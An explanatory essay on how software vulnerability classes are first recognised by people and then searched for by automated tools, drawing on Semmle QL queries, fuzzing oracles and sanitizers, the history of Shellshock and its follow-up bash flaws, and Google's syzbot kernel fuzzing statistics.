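# How people discover a kind of failure and automated tools then find its variants

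## What is a failure class, and what would count as an exception to the pattern?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program's makers meant to forbid, such as reading another user's data. Vulnerabilities tend to come in families because programmers copy one another's code and make the same wrong assumptions. In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) wrote that one reason to classify flaws is that a good classification shows how many flaws of a kind are already known and suggests ways to detect more.

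A common claim is that the discovery of these families of flaws follows a fixed order. A person recognises a new kind of flaw, someone writes a check for it that a machine can run, and the machine then finds many more flaws of the same kind, in far more code than people could read. Two prominent possible examples are Shellshock, a 2014 flaw in a Unix command shell, and Spectre, a 2018 flaw in the way processors guess which instructions to run next. If the order holds generally, it matters to anyone who relies on automated testing, because people would still have to discover new kinds of flaw themselves. That includes AI developers who automate their red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails).

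### One mistake and its relatives

Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, so a sum too large to fit can wrap round to a small number. C programmers often check for this with `if (x + y < x)`, because a sum smaller than one of its parts must have wrapped. The check doesn't work when x and y are 16-bit numbers, which go up to 65,535, because C widens small numbers to a larger type before adding them. 65,535 + 1 therefore comes out as 65,536 instead of 0, and the comparison is false. If the program then stores the sum in 16 bits, it wraps to 0 undetected.

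Microsoft's *Vulnerability hunting with Semmle QL, part 1* (2018) describes this mistake in Chakra, the JavaScript engine of the Edge browser, where the dead check led to memory corruption. After finding the cause, the company's security engineers wrote a query, which is a search over the structure of source code. It matches any comparison between a variable and a sum containing that variable, provided both numbers in the sum are narrower than 32 bits and the programmer has not explicitly narrowed the result again. The query found only the original flaw in Chakra, but it found several others in other Windows components. A second query, for a pointer that a web page's script could invalidate while the browser was still using it, found four flaws beyond the reported one, all critical. The engineers keep such queries in a central store and re-run them periodically to check new code for the same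 mistakes.

A failure class is a set of flaws that share one mistake or mechanism, so someone who understands one flaw knows how to look for the others. One example is overflow checks disabled by widening. An instance is one flaw in one system, such as the check in Chakra. A variant is another instance of a class that somebody has already recognised, such as any of the checks the query then found elsewhere in Windows.

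Zheng, Toffalini and colleagues, in *Squeezing Juicy Variant Bugs Out of Modern Browsers*, use "variant" in almost the same way, for a bug that shares its root cause with one developers have already fixed. An analyst marks only four places in the code of an old bug report, and their tool builds a search pattern from the marks. Scanning Chromium, the 46-million-line project behind the Chrome browser, then takes minutes. Scans of Chromium and a few other programs found 24 new bugs. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw, uses "variant" differently. In MITRE's *CWE Mapping Guidance*, a variant is the narrowest of four levels of description, below pillar, class and base.

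Counting instances also requires a rule. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. The main test in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) is whether developers can fix each flaw independently. If they can, the flaws should get separate identifiers. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier. If a buffer overflow happens only when an integer overflow does, the two count as one vulnerability. The number of CVEs is therefore roughly the number of separate repairs, and a thousand CVEs could belong to one class or to hundreds.

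### How broadly to draw a class

Whether a flaw is a variant or something new depends on how broad the class is. A class as broad as "memory errors" makes nearly every serious browser flaw a variant of something familiar, while a class as narrow as "this line of code" makes every flaw new.

The Chromium figures show how much the definition of a failure class can change a result. Zheng and colleagues collected 342 reports that earned bounties between October 2023 and October 2024. Of these, 252 concerned memory corruption, so under a broad definition about three quarters of the reports were further cases of a known kind of failure. Only 32 of those 252, or about 13%, counted as variants of a particular earlier report. The researchers chose to leave out bugs that someone had found independently and only later connected to a fixed one. Someone could therefore cite the same study as evidence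 that testing finds nothing but variants, or as evidence of the reverse.

A flaw can also belong to more than one class. *Introduction to Vulnerability Theory* (Christey and Harris, 2009) gives the example of a program that takes on administrator rights, uses them, and then gives them up without checking that the call to do so succeeded. In the code, this is a failure to check a return value, but at the level of the application it is a failure to make sure that privileges are gone, and CWE has a separate entry for each. Bishop and Bailey had already found that three older classification schemes all allowed the same flaw to be classified in more than one way.

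Fixing the rule for what counts as a new class before looking at any case makes it harder to adjust the rule to suit the case. A class is new if the descriptions published before it would not have led a competent tester to look for it. The nearest official parallel is in MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, which defines a "base weakness" as an abstract description that still has "sufficient details to infer specific methods for detection and prevention". One of its examples is a program that lets outsiders control a format string, the template that determines how a program prints its data. A tester who reads that knows to find the places where the program prints text and feed them formatting codes. MITRE lists "Incorrect Calculation" as a pillar, the most abstract level, and that description gives a tester no comparable guidance.

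By this rule, a class can be new even if it belongs to an older, very broad one. The rule also excludes some discoveries that felt new to the people who made them. The overflow check in Chakra probably doesn't qualify, because C's widening of small numbers is documented and a tester who knew about it had good reason to distrust that idiom. Microsoft's query is a small example of the sequence from diagnosis to automated search, but not of a new class.

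Deciding whether a class is new still takes some judgement, because an old, vague warning can look specific in hindsight. An earlier description should therefore count against novelty only if it names the mechanism and gives a tester something definite to try. Only published descriptions count, so a class that a spy agency had secretly exploited for years would still be new when someone first described it publicly.

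### How a fuzzer works

Microsoft's queries read code without running it. Fuzzing, the other main kind of automated search, means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. Purely random inputs rarely get far into a program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that does something only if a 32-bit input equals 42, which a random guess would match about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) tries. Producing a valid MP3 file by chance is far less likely still, so a music player would reject almost every random input and its deeper code would go untested.

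Most modern fuzzers get round this with coverage feedback, a measurement of which parts of the program an input reached. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025) describes a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person supplies some seeds, which are example inputs to start from. For a music player these might be a few ordinary MP3 files.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for instance by flipping some bits, adding a small number to a field, or deleting a block.
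3. It runs the program on the mutated input and records which parts of the code ran.
4. An oracle, the rule by which an automated test decides that a result is a failure, sorts the run into pass or fail, and the fuzzer keeps the failures for people to examine.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Then the cycle starts again.

The fifth step makes progress cumulative, because an input that gets past a program's first check becomes the starting point for attempts on the second. But coverage only guides the search. If the oracle does not detect the fault, inputs may reach the faulty line many times without anyone learning of it.

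The classic oracle is simple: a program fails if it crashes or hangs, and otherwise passes. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the project page of the group that invented fuzz testing, credits this simplicity, together with random input, for the technique's high degree of automation. But the oracle misses any failure that doesn't cause a crash or hang. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* gives the example of a Java compiler that responds to a program by printing the Gettysburg Address in Latin. The compiler would pass because it didn't crash. Memory errors can also go undetected. Manès and colleagues point out that an overflow may overwrite a pointer with another valid address, and the program then runs to the end and gives a wrong answer.

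A sanitizer closes part of that gap by adding code to a program to report one defined type of error when it happens, even if the program would not have crashed. The widely used AddressSanitizer keeps a map of valid memory addresses and checks it before each access, so it can catch a program reading past the end of a buffer or using memory that it has already released. These checks slow a program by 73% on average, according to Manès and colleagues. MemorySanitizer reports the use of memory that the program never filled in, and ThreadSanitizer reports when two threads access the same data at once and at least one of them is writing. A person had to define each of these errors before a tool could report it.

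Some oracles need no such definition. A general oracle checks a broad property, such as whether two runs give the same result, without describing any particular flaw. In differential testing, for example, the tester gives the same input to two programs that ought to behave alike and treats a disagreement as a likely bug. *SoK* (2024), a study of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, lists differential testing beside sanitizers among the more sophisticated oracles. The crash-or-hang rule is also a general oracle. General oracles matter for the pattern because they can flag a kind of failure that nobody has yet described.

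### Four questions, and two kinds of counterexample

"A fuzzer discovered it" can mean several things, and so can "a researcher discovered it". Four attribution questions separate them:

1. Who produced the first instance?
2. Who chose where to search?
3. Who supplied the oracle?
4. Who recognised the class?

For the overflow check in Chakra, Microsoft's engineers worked out the mechanism, chose the code to search and wrote the pattern that served as the oracle. Microsoft does not say how the original reporter found the first instance, which may have come from reading code or from a crash produced by a fuzzer. The account would be much the same in either case, so the first question has to be answered separately.

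The first and fourth questions have had different answers since the beginning of fuzzing. In 1988, students at Wisconsin fed random characters to Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of the programs they tried. The random input produced the crashes, but the students debugged each one, identified its cause and sorted the causes into categories. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* credits this analysis with making the work influential.

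Recognising a class means stating the shared mechanism well enough to direct a search elsewhere. Modern fuzzers sort their own crashes, but this is not recognition. A common method groups crashes by the functions that were running when the program stopped, on the assumption that similar crashes have similar causes. Manès and colleagues knew of no direct test of that assumption and saw reason to doubt it, because a program that corrupts its memory in one place may crash later in another. A sanitizer's label on a crash is not recognition either, since it repeats a definition written by the sanitizer's programmers. People can also fail to recognise a class. Christey and Harris warn that innovations "can be missed because they are mis-diagnosed as a common issue", so a tool might produce the first instance of a new class and its users might assign it to an existing one.

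In a weak counterexample to the pattern, a tool produces the first known instance of a class and people then recognise the class. In a strong counterexample, an automated system does both. Both require the class to be new under the rule above. A fuzzer that finds uses of released memory is not a counterexample, however many it finds, because people had already described that class.

Some borderline cases are easier to settle before looking at particular examples. If a person describes a mechanism and a tool then produces the first working instance, the case fits the pattern, because recognition came before the search. If people choose the target and write the oracle, but the tool finds a kind of failure that nobody had described, the case is a weak counterexample. It is stronger if the oracle was general, because people had not specified what the tool should look for. If an automated system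 explains one flaw and a person reading the explanation sees that the same mechanism must exist elsewhere, the case is again weak, because the person recognised the class. It becomes strong only if the system itself states the general mechanism, whether or not people later check the statement.

It is not rare for people to find variants by hand. Such cases count against the last step of the claim, that automated tools find the variants, but they are not counterexamples of either kind. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021), by Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, covers 24 flaws that attackers were caught using before a fix existed. Six were closely related to flaws already public, and some of the attacks differed from earlier ones by a line or two of code. Google Project Zero (2024) later wrote that fuzzing was "not succeeding at catching such variants"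 and that manual searching remained cost-effective for attackers. Recognising a class makes an automated search possible, but someone still has to work out how to express the idea in a form that a machine can check.

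## What happened after Shellshock was disclosed?

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands and runs them. On many Unix-like systems, other programs start bash to run commands for them. A program that starts another passes it a set of environment variables, which are named pieces of text holding settings such as the user's language. Bash also used these variables to pass functions, which are named lists of commands, to other copies of itself. When a user marked a function for export, bash wrote the function's text into an environment variable, and any copy of bash started from the first could read it back.

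The new copy treated any variable whose text began with the four characters `() {` as a function, whatever the variable's name. If a variable called `greet` contained `() { echo hello; }`, bash replaced the equals sign between the name and the text with a space. This produced the ordinary definition `greet () { echo hello; }`, which bash passed to the parser that reads users' commands. The parser kept reading after the closing brace, so bash ran any text that followed as a command before starting its own work.

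The flaw was dangerous because outsiders can set some environment variables. Under CGI, an old convention for web servers, the server copies a request's headers into environment variables and then starts the program that will answer the request. If that program used bash at any point, an attacker could run a command on the server by placing it after a function definition in a header. Wheeler's detailed history, *Shellshock* (2014), traces the code to 5 August 1989, so the flaw was 25 years old when someone reported it.

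### How Chazelas found the flaw

Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock on 12 September 2014 without using a fuzzer or reading bash's code. In July he had reported a flaw in how the GNU C library handles language settings (CVE-2014-0475). Combined with some questionable behaviour in bash, that flaw let people with limited access to a git server run unauthorised commands. Chazelas (2014) said he found Shellshock by thinking further about that attack route and about a bash feature he half knew.

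The route was ssh, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. Many ssh servers accept any client variable whose name starts with `LC_`, so that people can keep working in their own language. Chazelas vaguely remembered that bash exported functions through variables. He wrote in a 2014 answer on the Unix & Linux Stack Exchange site that he nearly dropped the idea, because the worst he could imagine was an attacker redefining a command called `LC_something`, and no such command exists, but then he wondered how bash read the definitions back in.

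He exported a harmless function, looked at the environment, and saw that bash marked functions by the variable's contents, not by its name as he had remembered. He tried putting an extra command in a variable's name, and bash ran it. Then he put one in the contents, after the function definition, and bash ran that too. The second result was much worse because an attacker could use any variable. That afternoon he reported the flaw, now CVE-2014-6271, to bash's maintainer, Chet Ramey, and to the security contacts of several Linux distributions.

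### The first patch and the flaws it left

Ramey wrote a patch the same day, but it "was easily bypassed", according to Chazelas's timeline (2014). The small group that knew of the flaw worked through several more versions of the patch in private, and by 16 September Ramey had fixes for every release back to bash 3.0. The group disclosed the flaw publicly on 24 September, shortly after 14:00 UTC.

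The published patch made bash stop at the end of the function definition. But bash still parsed every variable that began with the four characters, and people noticed within hours. At 16:36 UTC, Florian Weimer (2014), of Red Hat's security team, wrote to a public mailing list that the patch left bash's parser exposed to the network. "Bugs in those fairly large components could cause another critical issue," he warned. Michal Zalewski, the security researcher who wrote the fuzzer american fuzzy lop (AFL), shared the worry and suggested that bash export functions only through variables with a special prefix.

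Tavis Ormandy of Google publicly showed the first such bug at 21:17 UTC, about seven hours after the disclosure. His input ended in the middle of an instruction to write output to a file. The parser read past the end of the variable and took the file's name from the command that bash was about to run. Bash then created a file with that name and ran the rest of the command line as though it were the command. This bug became CVE-2014-7169. Zalewski (2014) reported that he and Ormandy had tried to turn it into a more immediate attack without success, but he concluded that the parser was fragile. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, while Zalewski thought attackers could make only limited use of it by itself.

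Two more parser errors followed, both probably useless to an attacker. Todd Sabin and Weimer independently found CVE-2014-7186, in which a function containing too many stacked redirections (instructions about where a command's input comes from or its output goes) overran a fixed-size array. Weimer also found CVE-2014-7187, a miscount by one in how the parser handled deeply nested loops.

Ramey's second official patch, on 26 September, fixed only the flaw Ormandy had found. Wheeler complained on the mailing lists that day that Ramey was playing "whack-a-mole" with a parser that nobody had designed to withstand attack.

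### Zalewski's fuzzing run

Meanwhile, Zalewski had run the standard version of the fuzzer AFL on bash's parser. He describes the run in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)* (2014), where RCE stands for remote code execution. He seeded AFL with one minimal, valid function definition, and a small wrapper put each mutated version in an environment variable and started bash. The run lasted a couple of hours on a single processor core.

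AFL had no knowledge of shell syntax, but coverage feedback let it build about a thousand distinct test cases from the one seed. At first it hit only known flaws, including Ormandy's and the array overflow. Then it produced two new ones:

- CVE-2014-6277 is a memory error. When the parser meets a certain kind of redirection, it creates a record but leaves one pointer in it unset. Bash later copies text from wherever that pointer happens to lead, and an attacker who has influenced the leftover contents of memory can choose the address. Some builds of bash overwrite fresh memory with a fixed value, which makes an attack much harder, but many Linux distributions had turned that option off.
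- CVE-2014-6278 runs commands directly, as the original flaw did. Commands nested inside a redirection confuse the parser, and it executes text that follows the function definition. It worked on bash 4.2 and 4.3 but not on much older versions. Zalewski suspected a change made a few years earlier, though he hadn't looked into it closely.

The first of these crashes the shell, so the usual check for crashes and hangs catches it. The second may not cause a crash, because running commands is a shell's job and bash can finish normally after running an attacker's command. Zalewski therefore had to look for more than crashes and hangs. In a mailing-list post of 30 September 2014, he listed three signs of failure, none of which should occur when bash reads in a function definition: "creation of a file, execution of a child process, or a crash".

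Zalewski's seed suited this test because its function body included an instruction to open a file for writing, which bash should store without running. If a mutated copy made a file appear on disk, bash had executed something during the import. Zalewski didn't say which of the three signs exposed CVE-2014-6278, but a stray file is the most likely. AFL saves crashing inputs automatically, but someone has to look for unexpected files in the working directory and match their creation times to the inputs AFL has kept.

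The run also found three of the four flaws already reported. The one it missed was probably the loop miscount, whose effects show up only under a sanitizer or a similar tool. Zalewski already knew of all four, so the test wasn't blind, but he had given the fuzzer a bare definition and no examples of the flaws. The rediscoveries are good evidence that an ordinary fuzzer could find this kind of error quickly once somebody aimed it at the right input.

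### Why nobody had fuzzed this input before

Zalewski thought that fuzzing or a manual audit would have had a good chance of finding the original flaw too. But he said that bash had no apparent reason to parse arbitrary environment variables, and "with no convincing reason to study or test the code, nobody did."

Bash's manual mentioned that users could export functions, but it didn't explain that bash supported this by checking every variable for four particular characters. Brian Fox, bash's first author, had described the format in a public message in September 1989, but as a feature, not a risk. Few people used function exports. Wheeler had worked with bash daily since about 1995 without knowing they existed, and Zalewski hadn't known either. In Zalewski's view, anyone with a background in Unix security who read about function exports in a book could have recognized the risk, but for years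 the people who knew about the feature weren't the ones who thought about attacks.

A sensible rule of thumb also led testers away from the problem. Someone who can set any environment variable can usually take over a program anyway, for instance by changing `PATH`, which lists where the system looks for programs. Security engineers therefore assumed that an attacker who controlled the environment had already won. The rule is sound when the attacker controls the variables' names, but web servers let strangers control only the contents of certain variables, which is normally harmless but was dangerous in bash.

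### Why the prefix worked

On 25 September Weimer (2014) posted a patch that built on Zalewski's suggestion and made Bash treat a variable as a function only if its name begins with `BASH_FUNC_` and ends with `()`. Ramey adopted the idea two days later in Bash's official patch 27, but with the ending `%%`. According to its description, the patch was meant "to avoid depending only on an environment variable's contents" when deciding what is a function.

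Attackers exploited Shellshock through the contents of environment variables. A web server puts `HTTP_` in front of the names it builds from request headers, so nobody can send a header that arrives as a variable beginning with `BASH_FUNC_`. Bash therefore no longer parses the header's text, even if it is malicious. Someone who can choose a variable's whole name could still reach the parser, but they could also change `PATH`, so they gain little from a parser bug.

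Weimer's patch repaired none of the parser errors. On 1 October the journalist Hanno Böck noted that both of Zalewski's flaws still worked in a fully patched bash if someone gave the parser input directly or used the special name. Ramey (2014) replied that fixes were on the way and released them over the next few days, though by then they hardly mattered for security. Sidhpurwala (2014) opened Red Hat's record of the second flaw, *CVE-2014-6278 bash*, which ends by classing it as an ordinary bug because the name change had "removed the exposure of the bash parser to untrusted input".

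Fixing flaws one at a time would have worked only if Ramey found every dangerous error in the parser of a program with about 100,000 lines of C. The prefix would work as long as attackers could not choose variable names, which someone could check without knowing how many parser errors remained. The operating systems NetBSD and FreeBSD went further and turned off automatic import altogether, following a patch by Christos Zoulas. Edge (2014) reported in *Bash gets shellshocked* that Zoulas thought it unwise to "expose bash's parser to the internet and then debug it live".

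Many of the first scripts for checking whether a computer was vulnerable were too narrow, like the first patch. They tested whether bash ran a command placed after a function's closing brace, so a machine with only the first patch passed. Zalewski later proposed testing whether bash would import a function from an ordinary variable at all, and Paul Vixie refined the test. A machine with only the first patch fails this test, which also detects exposure to parser errors that nobody has found yet.

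### Who found what

For the original flaw, the answer to all four attribution questions is Chazelas. He produced the first instance, chose where to look, and judged the result himself when bash ran a command it should have ignored. He also saw that the problem extended to every variable and to several network services.

The answers are more mixed for the flaws that followed. They all arose because bash parsed text from untrusted sources, so any error in the parser could give an attacker a way in. People recognised this before the fuzzer reported anything new, and Weimer put it in writing more than four hours before Ormandy published an example. Zalewski chose the target, supplied the seed and decided what would count as a failure, while AFL produced the inputs that triggered CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278. His criterion for failure was general and did not describe either flaw. Even so, the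 run is not a counterexample to the pattern, because people had already described the class of flaw.

Defined broadly, the class was old, since mixing data with executable code had caused problems for programmers long before 2014. Wheeler compares Shellshock to Apache Struts, a web framework that evaluated parts of incoming requests as program expressions. Unset pointers and overrun arrays were familiar too. But an earlier description makes a class old only if it gives a tester something definite to try, and no earlier warning that Wheeler records would have led a tester to bash's environment variables. By that rule, the exposed parser probably counts as a new class, though a narrow one. The Korn shell was not affected because its developers had decided against importing functions, and a search for similar problems elsewhere found an oddity in the Windows command shell but no attack that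 Wheeler knew of.

Shellshock supports the claim about the order of events better than the claim about numbers. The fuzzer was first to find only two of the five flaws reported after Chazelas's, though one of those two was the most serious of the five. It might have found more with further testing. On 9 October Ramey (2014) called the fuzzing "a promising approach" and wrote that he had asked Zalewski to keep running it against the patched shell, but had received no answer.

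### First fixes elsewhere

Incomplete first patches are also common in software other than bash. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, examined the 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is available) detected in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. In two cases, one in Windows and one in Chromium, developers had blocked the path that the demonstration attack took but had not fixed the underlying mistake, and attackers reached it by another path. The first fix for an iOS flaw checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small.

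Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counted 41 zero-days in all of 2022 and classed 17 of them (41%) as variants of previously reported flaws. That share was up from a quarter in 2020, but the rise is weak evidence of a trend because the yearly numbers are small and cover only the attacks that defenders caught.

Google's definition of "variant" is also broader than the one used here, because it includes old flaws that came back. Stone describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and accidentally reintroduced in 2016, and that attackers were using by 2022. Under the definition used here, that is the same flaw returning rather than a variant. The figures show how often a first fix fails to eliminate a known mistake. They don't show how attackers found the flaws that remained or returned, so they can't be used to judge whether tools or people are better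 at finding variants.

The 41% share is from 2022. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. It puts each of the four years before 2025 at between 60 and 100. Those years include 2022, so it must count more broadly than the report that found 41 zero-days that year. The difference between 41 and 90 therefore doesn't measure growth, and the 41% share can't simply be applied to the newer totals.

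## How does kernel fuzzing turn known types of error into thousands of bug reports?

Zalewski fuzzed bash for a couple of hours, following up on one person's discovery. Google has fuzzed the Linux kernel continuously since 2017, looking mostly for kinds of error that programmers already knew about. The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and stops programs from interfering with one another. Programs use system calls to request services from it, such as opening a file or sending a packet. An error in the code that handles these calls can let an ordinary user take over the machine.

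### From a description to a reproducer

Early kernel fuzzers made system calls with random arguments. According to *Syzkaller* (Vyukov, 2016), they tended to find shallow bugs and often left no way to reproduce them. One difficulty is that many calls depend on earlier ones. For example, to read from a file, a program has to pass `read` the number the kernel returned when the program opened the file, so a `read` without a successful `open` achieves little.

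Google's fuzzer syzkaller, which appeared in 2015, gets round this with descriptions of system calls. Its description of `read` is `read(fd fd, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])`. The first argument must be an open file, the second is space for the kernel to fill, and the third must equal the length of that space. The description of `open` specifies that the call produces an open file, so syzkaller usually puts an `open` before a `read` and passes the file to `read`.

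People write these descriptions. Syzkaller's guide for contributors, *Syscall descriptions*, advises them to study an interface, sometimes from its source code alone, and then list its calls and their legal values. It discourages them from adding odd values such as −1, even though unexpected values often trigger bugs, because the fuzzer easily generates those itself. The fuzzer has more trouble producing a correct sequence of calls that depend on one another. The descriptions therefore record how the kernel is supposed to be used and contain nothing about any particular bug.

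By 2016 there were descriptions for more than 1,200 calls, and Vyukov already thought that a small group could not describe every call. In *SyzDescribe*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2023) called writing descriptions by hand slow and error-prone, and built a tool that generates them for device drivers. Google's team was also working on automatic generation in 2024, but in *Syzbot BoF (LPC'24)*, Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2024) expected it to do poorly on complicated interfaces.

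Syzkaller uses the descriptions to generate short programs, such as one that opens a file, reads 42 bytes and closes it. It runs them in virtual machines, because a kernel crash brings down the whole machine. When engineers build a kernel for fuzzing, the compiler inserts a function call into every branch-free stretch of code to record which code runs. If a system call reaches code that the same call had not reached before, syzkaller cuts the program down to the part needed to reach that code and saves it for further mutation. It can also run neighbouring calls at the same time, which exposes many errors that depend on timing.

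syzkaller finds out whether something went wrong by reading the messages that the kernel prints on its console. These can be hard to read because several processors may print at once and scramble one another's lines. *syzbot* (Vyukov, 2018) describes a version that used 14 main rules, 74 sub-rules and more than 400 hard-coded names and fragments of output to recognise and label a crash. syzkaller also records a crash if the machine goes silent or drops its connection. The kernel has to detect most of the errors itself, because syzkaller "just stress-tests it and parses reports", as *Syzbot* (Nogikh, 2023) puts it.

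After a crash, syzkaller tries to produce a reproducer, a small program that triggers the same crash. According to its usage guide, syzkaller uses four virtual machines for this by default, removes anything that isn't needed to trigger the crash, and tries to turn the rest into a C program. This takes between a few minutes and an hour. It can fail, particularly if the crash depends on exact timing or on state that built up over many earlier programs.

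### syzbot and its totals

syzbot is the service that runs syzkaller continuously. It regularly builds the latest kernel, fuzzes it, and emails new crashes to the developers responsible for the code. In 2023 it used 25 copies of syzkaller on 150 to 200 virtual machines. A snapshot of syzbot's dashboard shows one copy running about 1.08 million programs in four and a half hours, or 67 a second. Developers can reply to a report with a proposed fix, and syzbot tests whether the reproducer still crashes the kernel.

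Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, count more than 13,500 bugs reported to the kernel's mailing lists since 2017. Nogikh (2026), in *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*, gives the current rate as about 1,500 a year.

The published totals don't all measure the same thing. Nogikh's slides for a talk in November 2023 list about 17,000 findings detected and about 6,000 reported to the Linux kernel mailing list, while the talk's abstract gives more than 10,000 found and published. At 1,500 a year, syzbot could not have gone from 6,000 to 13,500 in two years, so the 13,500 probably includes reports that the 6,000 leaves out. Reports also outnumber separate mistakes. In an earlier study, 47% of the syzbot reports examined duplicated at least one other.

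Not all of these bugs are vulnerabilities, and most kernel bugs are found in other ways. Qu's *Who Writes the Bugs?* analysed about 125,000 bug fixes in the kernel's history, whereas about 4,800 kernel commits (recorded changes to the code) mentioned syzbot or syzkaller by 2024. The first figure covers a longer period, so the comparison is rough. Some of the newer methods use language models. Tan (2026), in *[RFC] VEGA*, reports hundreds of valid kernel bugs found by a code-auditing tool begun that February.

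Fixing bugs is still slow work for people. In *Beyond Crash-to-Patch*, Bai, Alghythee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the histories of 6,946 fixes linked to syzbot and described how reviewers send patches back for revision before accepting them. syzbot now uses a language model to draft some fixes for human review, and developers had merged nine of them by early August 2026.

### One sanitizer for each kind of error

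Many errors don't crash the kernel immediately, so syzbot relies on sanitizers built into the kernel it tests. Three of these sanitizers cover most of the classes of error discussed here.

KASAN, the Kernel Address Sanitizer, is the kernel's version of AddressSanitizer. It reports invalid memory accesses and makes the kernel run at roughly half speed.

KMSAN, the Kernel Memory Sanitizer, is the kernel counterpart of MemorySanitizer and reports the use of uninitialised memory. It keeps a shadow copy of memory that records which bits have a known value, and updates it as the kernel calculates. *The Kernel Memory Sanitizer (KMSAN)*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, gives the example `c = a | b`, where `a` is 0xff and the program never set `b`. Each bit of `c` is 1 if the same bit is 1 in either `a` or `b`, so the lowest byte of `c` is 0xff whatever `b` contains, and KMSAN treats that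 byte as initialised. The other three bytes depend on `b`, so KMSAN marks them as uninitialised. It reports an error only when the kernel uses an uninitialised value in a way that matters, such as basing a decision on it or sending it to a user's program, where it might reveal secrets.

KCSAN, the Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer, looks for data races, the conflicts between threads that ThreadSanitizer reports in ordinary programs. In the kernel, a conflict counts as a data race only if at least one access is "plain", meaning that the programmer has not marked it as safe for concurrent use. According to Elver (2020), *Data-race detection in the Linux kernel*, KCSAN sets a watch on the address of about one memory access in 2,000 and makes the thread wait for up to 80 microseconds. It reports a race if another thread makes a conflicting access during the wait or if the value changes. Because KCSAN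 checks only a sample of accesses, it can easily miss a rare race, so it works best with a fuzzer that keeps the kernel busy.

### What happened when people added a tool or a description

The clearest jump in reports followed KCSAN. In November 2018, Vyukov listed data races and information leaks among the kernel bugs that were "not detectable yet". Elver (2019) announced the tool on 20 September in *Kernel Concurrency Sanitizer (KCSAN)*. KCSAN found more than 300 distinct data races in two days of testing that month, according to Slashdot's *Google Finds Hundreds Of Data-Race Conditions In The Linux Kernel* (2019). Elver said the engineers had been running it through syzkaller, according to Linux Adictos' *Google discovered hundreds of Race Conditions in the Linux Kernel using KCSAN*.

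The 300 races found in two days must already have been in the kernel, and fuzzers had probably run programs through much of the same code before. The races were detected now because the oracle had changed. Their number is a weaker guide to how much harm they could do. By August 2020 syzbot had about 350 KCSAN reports, developers had made only about 60 known fixes for data races, and Elver named filtering and prioritising the reports as the biggest challenge.

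KMSAN had found 110 bugs by November 2018, when it was still a separate project outside the official kernel.

New descriptions have had a similar effect. On 20 September 2020, contributors added descriptions of 20 file systems, the parts of the kernel that organise data on a disk, to syzkaller. One of these file systems, nilfs, had contained a memory leak since August 2014. syzbot had been running for three years, unable to reach the leak, and found it 57 days after the descriptions were added. In *SyzRetrospector*, Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian (2024) worked out when syzbot could first have found each of 559 bugs. New or corrected descriptions made 21 of them possible to find in 2019, 59 in 2020 and 15 in 2021. Contributors changed more lines of description in 2019 than in 2020, so the number of bugs depended on what they described as well as how much they wrote.

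The evidence from 2024 is harder to interpret. syzbot reported 1,479 bugs from January to August, compared with 944 in the same months of 2023. Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues credit 144 findings to bcachefs, a file system that syzbot had just begun to fuzz. Even if all 144 fell within those eight months, they would account for about a quarter of the increase. The team had also rewritten parts of the fuzzing engine that year. A new method of restoring the virtual machine after each program runs detected more than 60 bugs in a month that no other copy of syzkaller had found. In 2025, support for Rust code initially led to just eight findings.

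A single check can expose a bug. From February 2015, a driver for a USB television receiver could send a request in the wrong direction, and the request would simply fail. On 22 May 2021, a developer added a warning to the kernel's USB code for requests with mismatched directions, and syzbot reported the bug two days later.

### Why bugs stayed out of reach

When Bursey and colleagues wrote the first version of their study, syzbot had reported about 5,570 bugs and developers had patched 4,604. On average, more than 405 days passed between a bug's entry into the kernel and its discovery. For bugs older than syzbot, the researchers counted from 22 July 2017, the date of syzbot's first find.

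The researchers wanted to know how much of that time syzbot had spent searching for bugs it was able to find. For each bug, their tool, SyzRetrospector, first confirmed that fuzzing could trigger it in the kernel version where syzbot had found it. The tool then rebuilt the kernel, syzkaller and the descriptions from earlier dates, and used binary search to find the earliest combination that still triggered the bug. By rolling back one component at a time, it could identify the change that had made it possible for syzbot to find the bug. To make this feasible, the researchers limited each run to around 20 relevant calls and supplied the known reproducer as a seed. The work still took three and a half months. They checked 50 results by hand and found 44 correct.

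For about 331 of the 405 days, syzbot could not have found the bug, and for the other 74 it could have but hadn't yet. More computing power mainly shortens this second period. In a test, doubling the number of virtual machines from the usual ten roughly halved it. The first period, about 82% of the total, ended only when somebody changed the kernel, the fuzzer or its descriptions.

The averages are a poor guide to the typical bug because a few bugs went undiscovered for years. Bursey and colleagues used percentiles instead in a later version covering 695 bugs. The median bug was out of reach for 100 days, but a quarter were out of reach for at least 531 days. By December 2025, the median time from introduction to discovery across syzbot's finds was 51 days and the 75th percentile was 291 days, according to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025).

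The later version also breaks down what had to change before syzbot could find each bug:

| Change that brought the bug within reach | Share of 695 bugs |
|---|---|
| None (syzbot could always have found it) | 31.5% |
| Some other change to the kernel's code | 23.3% |
| A new or corrected call description | 20.6% |
| The repair of another bug that got in the way | 13.8% |
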